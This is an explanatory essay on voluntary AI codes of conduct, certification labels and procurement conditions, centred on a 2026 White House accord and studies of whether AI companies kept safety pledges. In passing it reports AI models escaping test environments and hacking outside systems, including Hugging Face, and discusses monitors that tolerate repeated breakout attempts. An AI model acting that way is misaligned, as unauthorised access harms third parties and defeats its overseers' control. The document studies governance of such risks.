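# Voluntary AI codes of conduct, certification labels and procurement requirements, and whether they can replace state regulation

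## What codes, labels and buying conditions are, and what they might replace

Voluntary AI governance is the set of rules that companies building or selling artificial intelligence (AI) accept without being required to by law. Companies sign codes of conduct, which are written promises about how they will behave. They also hire outside firms to examine their products or management, and show customers the resulting certificates. Customers write conditions into contracts, and suppliers must meet them to make the sale. Most of these practices are older than AI and come from trade in manufactured goods. Governments have encouraged their use for AI, sometimes as a first step towards law and sometimes in place of it. People disagree about how far these practices can replace law, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

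### One product, from promise to purchase

Suppose a small software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a city wants to buy it to fill its own vacancies. To train the tool, the company had to define a "good" employee, and it chose people who are rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, examines almost the same choice. If poorer people live further from work and so are delayed by traffic more often, and if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the tool will rank them lower even when they do the job better, without anyone intending it. A code of conduct, a certification label and the city's buying conditions would each address this flaw at a different point before the sale, or miss it.

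The vendor begins by signing its trade association's code of conduct, which includes a promise to avoid unfair bias. *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), an EU consumer law, defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that no law imposes and that sets out the behaviour of traders who agree to be bound by it. The vendor's promise is hard to check because the code gives no method for measuring "unfair bias".

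A standard can supply the method. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use and is not compulsory. The treaty calls the compulsory kind a "technical regulation". Whether an AI standard covers the organisation or the product matters a good deal. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard, covers how a company runs its AI work. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for rating the fairness of an AI system itself. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists both. The vendor could follow every procedure in ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a tool that penalises long commutes, if nobody questioned the choice of lateness.

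Somebody then has to look, and that is the audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that certifiers share, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements that exist beforehand. The name of the audit depends on who performs it:

- In a first-party audit the vendor examines itself. Hiring a consultant changes nothing if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control.
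- In a second-party audit somebody with a user's interest does the work, such as the city. ISO/IEC also put regulators that protect consumers in this group, next to the purchasers, which may surprise anyone who thinks of the state as the neutral outsider.
- In a third-party audit the auditor is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool.

A third-party audit may end in certification, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so the vendor has to find a certification body. A management-system certificate may cover less than buyers assume. CASCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from ISO's committee on conformity assessment, explains that such a certificate covers only the management system, not the organisation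 or its products. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore very indirect evidence about how this tool ranks people. ISO/IEC also states that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The certifier repeats its checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

The label is the part that the public sees, a seal on the vendor's website showing that a certificate exists. The annex to the European Union's 2005 directive bans outright displaying a trust mark without authorisation and falsely claiming to have signed a code. This keeps the claims truthful but does not raise the standard behind the seal.

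Accreditation is meant to give the city a reason to trust the certifier. An accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment, but it does not assess the tool itself. ISO/IEC allow the accreditation body's own authority to come from various sources, including government, contracts and market acceptance.

The last of the three is the procurement requirement, a condition that the vendor must meet to win or keep the contract. EU procurement law, in *Article 43 Labels*, lets a public buyer demand a specific label as proof if the label's criteria concern the thing being bought and are objectively verifiable and non-discriminatory. The city could not demand a seal for energy-saving offices, because it has nothing to do with ranking CVs. The city can also ask for something that no label offers, such as a trial of the tool on its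 own past applicants, with results for each ethnic group. Once both sides sign the contract, the city can require the vendor to drop the lateness measure or lose the money.

An applicant whom the tool ranks low did not sign the code, never sees the audit and is not a party to the contract. She has to rely on the law, and Zuiderveen Borgesius names non-discrimination law and data protection law as the most relevant kinds. That protection is also imperfect, because people often cannot tell why a system decided as it did and so may never learn that they have a complaint.

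### From self-regulation to binding law

It helps to place these instruments on a line, according to who writes the rule, who checks it and who can punish a breach.

Self-regulation and ordinary binding law are two ends of a range, with co-regulation in the middle. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which deals with television and video platforms, describes self-regulation as businesses and associations adopting guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves", and monitoring and enforcing them. The European Union's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) defined co-regulation as a legislative act that entrusts recognised private parties with achieving its objectives. The 2018 directive adds that public authorities recognise the scheme, audit its processes and fund it, and should be able to step in if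 it misses its objectives.

| Instrument | Who writes | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own principles | The company | The company | Nobody, apart from customers and the press |
| An association's code of conduct | The association and its members | The association, if anyone | The association, by expulsion; the state only for false claims |
| A certificate under a voluntary standard | A standards body | An independent certifier | The certifier, by suspending or withdrawing the certificate |
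| A procurement requirement | The buyer, often borrowing a standard | The buyer or its auditor | The buyer, under the contract |
| Co-regulation | The legislature sets the goal, private bodies the detail | Private bodies, under public audit | Private bodies first, then the state |
| Binding law | The legislature | A regulator | The regulator and the courts |

Procurement requirements are hard to classify as either voluntary rules or state regulation. A vendor can choose not to bid, so the requirement is voluntary in one sense, but once the vendor signs, it is as binding as any other contract term. When the buyer is a city, a public authority is also setting rules for a company without legislation.

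Pure self-regulation is also uncommon, and at EU level the Commission generally helps start it, according to 2015 European Commission guidance quoted by EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups. EDRi objects that by starting such schemes, officials can introduce measures that are voluntary only in name, through companies that do not have a state's human rights obligations.

Private bodies still write rules when the state passes a law. Agarwal and Nene divide AI governance into five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools, and certification. For example, a law may require fairness, a standard sets out what fairness involves, a procedure fixes how to test for it, a tool measures it, and a certificate records the result. Governments and multilateral organisations are the primary owners of only the first layer. The scheme is a proposal, and its allocation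 of roles is debatable (it lists developers among the owners of certification, which by ISO's definition has to come from an independent body). But the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, already relies on technical standards for its operational detail.

### From ethics principles to brokered pledges

The first wave of AI self-regulation, from about 2016 to 2019, consisted mostly of principles. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI to formulate best practices. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the Asilomar principles. A Montreal declaration, a list from the international union federation UNI and an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE date from the same period. Zuiderveen Borgesius called such principles laudable but criticised them for being non-binding and often too abstract to guide anyone.

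In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that much of the talk of ethics offered an easy alternative to government regulation. This became known as "ethics washing", a term Wagner credits to the legal scholar Chris Marsden. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company acted, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Another example is the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner objects that those rights are already binding, so restating them as ethics turns them into something nobody can enforce in court.

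This is a short essay with a handful of examples, and it cannot show how common the behaviour was. The charge fits some companies badly: a few of the largest released software tools for putting their principles into practice, and about ten firms said publicly that AI needed government regulation too. Wagner did not dismiss all ethical commitments either, and proposed six minimum conditions for taking one seriously:

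1. Outsiders take part early and regularly.
2. Somebody independent oversees the commitment.
3. The reasons for decisions are open to view.
4. The list of values is stable, with a plausible justification for what is on it.
5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental or human rights.
6. The text explains how the commitment relates to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

The CV vendor's code could promise fairness on every page and meet none of these.

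By the early 2020s attention had moved from principles to instruments that somebody could check. The European Union's 2021 impact assessment for what became the AI Act listed a voluntary labelling scheme as its first option. Another option combined mandatory requirements for high-risk AI with codes of conduct for the rest. A year later RAND Europe, a policy research institute, surveyed the available labels and codes through a literature review, interviews and a crowdsourcing exercise with experts. Microsoft commissioned the work, but RAND Europe kept full editorial control. RAND Europe divided the labels and codes into two groups. Labels, seals and certification schemes set criteria and assess an AI application against them, generally through an audit. Codes of conduct and codes of ethics state what an organisation should do.

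Both families aimed to raise trust in AI products and make them easier to compare, but many of the schemes were not yet widely accepted, and some were only proposals. One obstacle was the cost of assessment, which weighs most on small firms like the CV vendor. Another was that criteria that suit one use or culture may not suit another. The number of competing schemes could also confuse buyers and lower trust. RAND Europe suggested involving independent and reputable organisations. It also suggested evaluating the schemes over time, which implies that in 2022 there was little evidence on whether they worked.

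In 2023 governments began to broker voluntary commitments themselves. That July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made commitments on safety and security to the White House. The G7 group of large economies followed with its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry department, the code covers matters such as information sharing, security controls and the protection of personal data. In 2024 the G7 engaged the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to develop a way of monitoring who adopts the code. The White House Accord of 2026 is another such pledge. The state hosts and publicises these arrangements, but companies can choose not to join.

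### Three claims about what self-regulation can do

People who favour codes and labels can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easily passed off as evidence for another.

The boldest claim is that self-regulation can replace state rules. *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah, presents private governance as an alternative way of establishing order, alongside whatever legislators do. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that the state need not make AI-specific rules. That would work only if private instruments did everything the law does for the rejected applicant, which means binding vendors that never volunteered, detecting the flaw, penalising the vendor and giving her some remedy.

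A more modest claim is that self-regulation can fill the gap until rules exist. Anna Jobin, a researcher on AI soft law (rules without legal force), told Tech Monitor that for new technologies "soft law precedes hard law because it can be accomplished much faster". On this view, codes only have to be better than nothing for a few years, as long as they don't delay the law meant to replace them. Wagner complained that they do delay it.

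The third claim is that self-regulation can only complement state rules. Under the 2018 media directive, self-regulation may be a complementary method of carrying out certain provisions, but "should not constitute a substitute for the obligations of the national legislator". The Council of Europe's *Self- and Co-regulation*, also about media, states that "legislative and punitive powers must remain with the state". Writing about AI, Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that protecting human rights cannot be left to self-regulation. The UN Guiding Principles on business and human rights likewise give states a duty to protect people from abuse by companies.

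A 2003 EU agreement set a stricter rule than any of these. It excluded self-regulation and co-regulation wherever fundamental rights or important political options were at stake. On a plain reading, that would cover a tool that may discriminate between job applicants. EDRi noted that the EU institutions ignored this rule while it was in force, and that the replacement text negotiated in 2015 left it out.

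A finding that signatories of a code behave better than other companies would support all three claims, so it cannot help us choose between them. The first claim depends on what happens when companies never sign and when a breach harms people. The second depends on how codes affect the timing of legislation. The third needs evidence that codes and certificates add something that the law would not achieve without them.

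## How voluntary codes are made and what signatories promise

Anyone checking whether companies keep an AI code first has to establish what it commits them to, which is often harder than it sounds. The same questions apply to any AI code: who wrote the text, who could sign it, what each clause requires, whether an outsider could tell if a company had complied, what date applies, who monitors compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks its promise or leaves.

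The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, is a useful text to try them on because it is very short, it covers several leading frontier developers, and some of its promises have had dates since early December. "Super intelligence" here means AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use the new term instead of the old one.

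### Who wrote the accord and who signed it

Trump published the official text on Truth Social. It has two pages, one of them for signatures, and is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". News reports use both names for it.

It is less clear who drafted the accord. It came out of a White House meeting between Trump and the executives, after several incidents in which AI models got into other people's computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. The signatories write as "we" and refer to "each of our companies", so the accord reads as the companies' own promise, with the President as a kind of witness.

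Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed, for xAI according to the September reports but for SpaceX, another of his companies, according to the December ones. The difference matters because the accord commits the company that signed to setting up a committee of its board. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both were among the seven companies that made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. No Chinese or European developer signed either, so the accord doesn't cover the models they release.

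*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about the voluntary standards that companies follow on decarbonisation, gives some idea of what careful drafting would involve. It calls on standards bodies to disclose their funding, keep any single interest group from dominating, and choose representatives of the public without industry's involvement. They should also show what became of each comment they received, including their reasons for rejecting any. The accord looks poor by comparison, because everyone who signed it, apart from Trump, helps to run a company that it covers. This may not matter much where the text only needs technical knowledge, which the companies have, but it matters more where the text has to settle how much safety is enough.

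### The four layers

The core of the accord is a set of what it calls "four layers of controls and audits". The news agency report carried in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the wording:

1. **Internal controls.** Companies "implement robust internal controls" that track what their models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and once in use. (Alignment means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend.) The controls cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
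2. **An internal checking team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same thing.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

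The agency's report describes the accord as "mandating" these layers. Mascellino's summary says companies "should" establish them, which fits a voluntary text better. Someone who read only the agency's report could easily mistake the accord for a regulation.

An audit of whether a system is "operating as intended" can only be as strict as the company's own requirements, because each company decides what its system is intended to do. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises an alarm only after a model has tried ten times to break out of its test environment. The internal team and the external auditor could both truthfully confirm that the system works as intended, without having to ask whether ten is a sensible number.

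The hacking clause is different because outsiders can sometimes see the result. If a signatory's model breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital may well notice without any access to the developer's offices. But the companies promise only controls meant to prevent break-ins, not that no break-in will happen, so after an incident a company can still maintain that its controls were robust and that it was unlucky.

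The public would have trouble following the rest because the auditors' findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. The accord also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out, so each company picks its own. What makes such an auditor independent is also disputed. The accord's stated purpose is to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but the public would have to base that confidence mostly on the fact that an audit took place.

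### Two promises about the same controls

In early December the six companies agreed on more specific commitments with the administration. One covers the same technical controls as the accord's first layer, so their wording is easy to compare.

The September promise is to "implement robust internal controls". Outsiders cannot test whether a company has done this, and it is doubtful that insiders can. A company could call its controls robust whether it ran a single automated check each month or had fifty people reading logs around the clock. The phrase "areas like cybersecurity" does not specify which other areas are covered, so nobody could show that a company that ignored, say, models that manipulate their users had left anything out. The promise also has no deadline, so a company that has done nothing by next summer can say that it is still implementing the controls.

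The six companies have promised to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. From 1 January, anyone can check online whether each has done so. A company that hasn't published a roadmap by then will have missed the deadline, and it would be hard to dispute what the promise meant.

The difference comes down to four things an outsider needs from a clause: who has to act, what they have to do, by when (or after what event), and where the evidence will be. The September promise specifies only who has to act. The location of the evidence is the easiest to overlook. In December the companies also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, which sounds as definite as publishing a roadmap, but a company can sign a contract with an auditor without telling anyone. A journalist would have to ask each of the six companies for the auditor's name,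 and they have not promised to answer. The roadmap clause is easier to check because it commits the companies to "announce" the roadmap.

A promise can be easy to check and still require little. A roadmap that schedules every serious safeguard for 2029 would fully satisfy the December promise, and a company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring a small firm on 30 December for a week's work. Someone who only counted kept promises would count both as successes. By contrast, the CV vendor's promise to avoid unfair bias, discussed in the previous section, would be very valuable to a rejected applicant if anyone could tell whether the vendor had kept it.

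The companies could have made a more specific promise, such as telling the government within three days whenever one of their models entered an outside system without permission. That clause would state who must report what, to whom and by when, and the hacked organisation could contradict a false report. The signatories probably had two reasons for choosing vaguer wording. The first is that six competitors who disagree about safety can agree on the word "robust" much faster than on a number, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as deliberately light-touch. The second and better reason is that precise tests go out of date quickly when models improve this fast. The companies did agree to meet regularly to write updated standards and best practices, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*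 (Webindia123, 2026). If those meetings produce specific tests, the vague clause will have been a reasonable placeholder.

### The dates, and what has none

The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, agreed the first ones with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

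- form an internal team to monitor model safety,
- hire an external auditor, and
- announce the roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The word "aim" makes the second commitment considerably weaker, because a company that misses the deadline can still say that it aimed to hold the meeting.

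The auditors have no set date for starting or finishing their work. The companies also have no common deadline for having the safeguards fully working, and each company's timing will depend on the roadmap it writes for itself. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the new controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but that nobody has yet defined these areas.

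The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies have to hire the auditor a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so in January an auditor may have a contract but no standards to audit against. This could turn out well if the auditor gets a say in the standards, but the auditor would then be checking companies against rules it had helped write.

The auditor's task has also shifted a little. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls were working, but in the White House's December statement auditors "monitor model safety". Assessing controls would mean examining alarms, logs and procedures, much like certifying how a company manages its AI. Monitoring model safety is closer to product testing and would require examining the model itself, for instance to find out whether it helps people make chemical weapons. The companies can choose the narrower task of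 assessing controls and still cite the accord's wording.

### Monitoring, breach and exit

The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the nearest thing the accord has to a monitor. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That is stronger than anything in the accord's four layers, none of which mentions reporting incidents to the government. Since December, according to Faisal, the task force and the companies have communicated through the Frontier Model Forum. This may save time, but it also means that the government hears from the companies through a body that the industry runs and that Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, helped to found.

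None of these commitments carries a penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The December deadlines have not changed this. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but adds that the consequences of missing them, if any, are unknown. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding" but judges that the December meeting "adds heft" to it. Semafor's description is closer to the facts, because missing a deadline would be embarrassing and there were no deadlines before December.

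Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", a phrase CBS News quoted in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The comparison is limited, because courts enforce constitutions. A moral obligation can still change what a company does if customers, employees or the press hold it to its word. But they have to know about a breach first, and the accord keeps most of the relevant evidence inside the company. A Newsweek commentary reported in *Media Monitor* (2026) objected that morality is perhaps the last word one associates with corporate boardrooms, and it now has to regulate one of the most dangerous tools in the world.

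The four layers contain no procedure for leaving. A company could presumably announce its withdrawal or quietly stop taking part, but it might not feel free to, because the same government buys from these companies and controls exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips. EDRi's complaint about schemes that are voluntary only in name might apply here, although a departing company would break no identifiable rule.

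### Five other pledges

The accord is one of several voluntary codes. After the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code of 2023, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Two more codes appeared within a month of each other in late 2026. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is dated 9 November, and the description of it here is based on The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the Dumfries House Principles, which appeared in early December, two months after King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

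| Text | Who accepted it | Checks by outsiders | Dated promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven US companies at first | Independent experts help test models before release | None |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Open to any developer of advanced AI | Recommends independent testing | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, from several continents | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" | A published safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France |
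| White House Accord, 2026 | Six US companies | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | Five, added in December |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others | None reported | None reported |

The oldest text, from 2023, is in some ways the firmest on outside testing. In it, the companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and to using outsiders for part of it. The Seoul and Paris texts qualify the same idea with "as appropriate" and "where appropriate", leaving the company to judge what is appropriate. The accord has no such qualifier, but its auditor can review the company's controls without testing a model.

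Only the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a set threshold. This is a much bigger promise than anything in the accord, which requires companies to fix problems but never to halt. Its weakness is that each company decides for itself the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable. An outsider can check that a company has a framework containing a threshold, but the company can set the threshold so high that its models never reach it. The Paris Call has no common risk limits either.

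The texts also differ on what the public gets to see. Under the 2023 commitments, companies publish a report with every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The Hiroshima code contains a similar recommendation, and the OECD now collects and publishes companies' accounts of how they follow the code. Both clauses are easy to check, because model releases are public and anyone can see whether a report was published. The Seoul signatories also promised openness, except for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The accord is a step backwards from these texts because its reports go to the board rather than to the public.

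The 2023 text limited its commitments in two ways. They applied only to generative models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as GPT-4, so on a strict reading they would not cover a new model slightly weaker than the best existing one. They were also to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The accord's signatories, by contrast, said they were committed to their measures whether or not a law required them, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

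The Dumfries House Principles are the hardest to test. Developers agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment, with further principles on prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They resemble the ethics principles of the late 2010s, and Wagner's complaint about those applies here too. They may still be of some use, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the occasion to say publicly that the company should not build an autonomous entity to which people risk ceding control, and others may later cite that statement against the company.

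With this many texts, companies can choose which to sign. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. Google and Microsoft both signed the Dumfries House Principles. Only a few developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed all three. A customer told that a vendor "has signed up to AI safety commitments" therefore needs to ask which ones. Unlike the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, none of these texts is backed by a statute.

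### Why a voluntary text, and who objects

Trump told reporters that the companies should be left to police themselves because frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can go after people who misuse the models. Duball noticed that this list omits the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and is therefore the agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

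The complexity argument has some merit, since developers do know their models best, but it applies to external auditors as much as to government inspectors. If outsiders cannot examine the models, the external auditor cannot either, and one of the accord's four layers is worthless. If an auditor can examine them with enough access and expertise, a government inspector could do the same. The argument then rests only on who currently employs the experts, which a government could change by hiring some.

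A second reason is speed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the legislative proposals in an earlier House report obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. The companies agreed the accord while Congress was at an impasse. This supports the accord as a stopgap, as Duball describes it, though Trump's own opposition to federal legislation is one reason for the lack of it.

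The executives mostly defended the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it "a start" and said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. The Trump adviser David Sacks, by contrast, celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as treating the work as finished. The accord's supporters therefore disagree about whether it fills a gap until there is law or makes law unnecessary, and its sentence about future legislation is vague enough to allow either view.

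The framework also drew support from outside the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but said other questions about governing the technology remained open.

The critics' main objection concerns incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the radio network NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. In Pascal's view, developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing, and other people suffer the consequences. Under the accord, a company still loses ground to its competitors if it spends three extra months on safety, and faces no penalty if it doesn't.

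On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI therefore already had people who saw the problem, which is roughly the purpose of the accord's internal checking team, but they lacked the power to make the company act. The accord has companies "empower" the team and makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes what the team finds. That is a sensible response to this kind of failure if the team has real power. But this evidence comes from only one company and doesn't show how often the others listen to their staff.

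Some law still applied in the meantime. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud statute when its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claimants argue that it is no defence that the models acted autonomously. Because the case rests on a statute, it would have gone ahead in the same way if OpenAI had never signed the accord.

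## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Several research groups have compared AI companies' promises with their later actions. Almost all of them had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, so their results are better evidence about openness than about safety. Even so, the same kinds of promise tend to score well or badly across studies.

### Scoring the White House commitments

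The most detailed study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025). It scored all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments, from the original seven in 2023 to Apple in July 2024.

The commitments did not specify how much a company had to do, so the researchers wrote their own scoring criteria. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored one point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator, and zero if the researchers found no such document. They ignored leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024.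 Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 52%. (Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, but the individual company scores average 52.5%.) Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

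The results for single indicators, which Wang and colleagues also report, vary much more than the averages:

| What the company promised to do | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
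| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk that the commitments name | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The main weakness of this design is that it scores non-disclosure as failure. A company that guards its weights closely but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that leaves them on an unprotected server. Developers have strong commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing their models, and good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves, so many of the zeros for weight security probably reflect non-disclosure. Others may occur because the promise doesn't suit some of the signatories, which hardly develop models at all.

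Wang and colleagues concede that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They defend their approach by arguing that the commitments were public and prominent, that companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and that one stated aim was to earn public trust. They also point out that, for each indicator of weight security, at least one company had publicly disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone break in. These are good reasons for companies to disclose more, but a company that hasn't published its practices may still have kept its promises.

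Leaving out weight security would raise the average from 52% to only about 56%. The average also contains an error in the companies' favour, because eight of them got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images even though they made no audio or image models. Without those points, the average would fall to about 49%. So "about half" is a fair summary of what the companies could show, though silence may well have lowered the other scores too.

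The commitment on public reporting is the clearest test, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. But even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the points for reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses.

A point is also a poor measure of how well a company kept a promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, gives a similar example. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, but the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks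 that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly, and that the wording was vague enough to allow this.

### When companies had promised to report

In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. One of its eight commitments was to be transparent with the public, so a company that stayed silent broke at least that promise. This makes silence easier to interpret than in the White House study.

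In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed how well the companies kept their commitments. It collected what each company had reported on three occasions: in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in an update for the accord's website that September, and in reply to the center's own request in December. For each company, it rated every commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, and kept the best rating from the three occasions. It excused companies from commitments that could not apply to them (Arm, which designs processors, did not need a policy on deceptive content). It accepted everything the companies wrote as true.

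Even under these generous rules, the companies addressed only 66% of the commitments on average. While 85% of them gave Senator Warner some information, fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 replied to the Brennan Center. Companies may have been more willing to answer Warner because he then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had power over them, although other explanations are possible. According to the method appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report at all. The rest went to companies whose reports skipped the commitment.

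Some of the reports were hard to use. The Brennan Center had asked for specific actions under each numbered commitment in both the White House pledge and the election accord. Amazon (2025) replied with eight dimensions of responsible AI, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and a description of its invisible watermarks, and did not mention elections. The watermarks are relevant to deceptive images, but a reader would have to work out which promise each item was meant to fulfil. Google's reply to Warner was more useful because it named something that could be checked, a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking.

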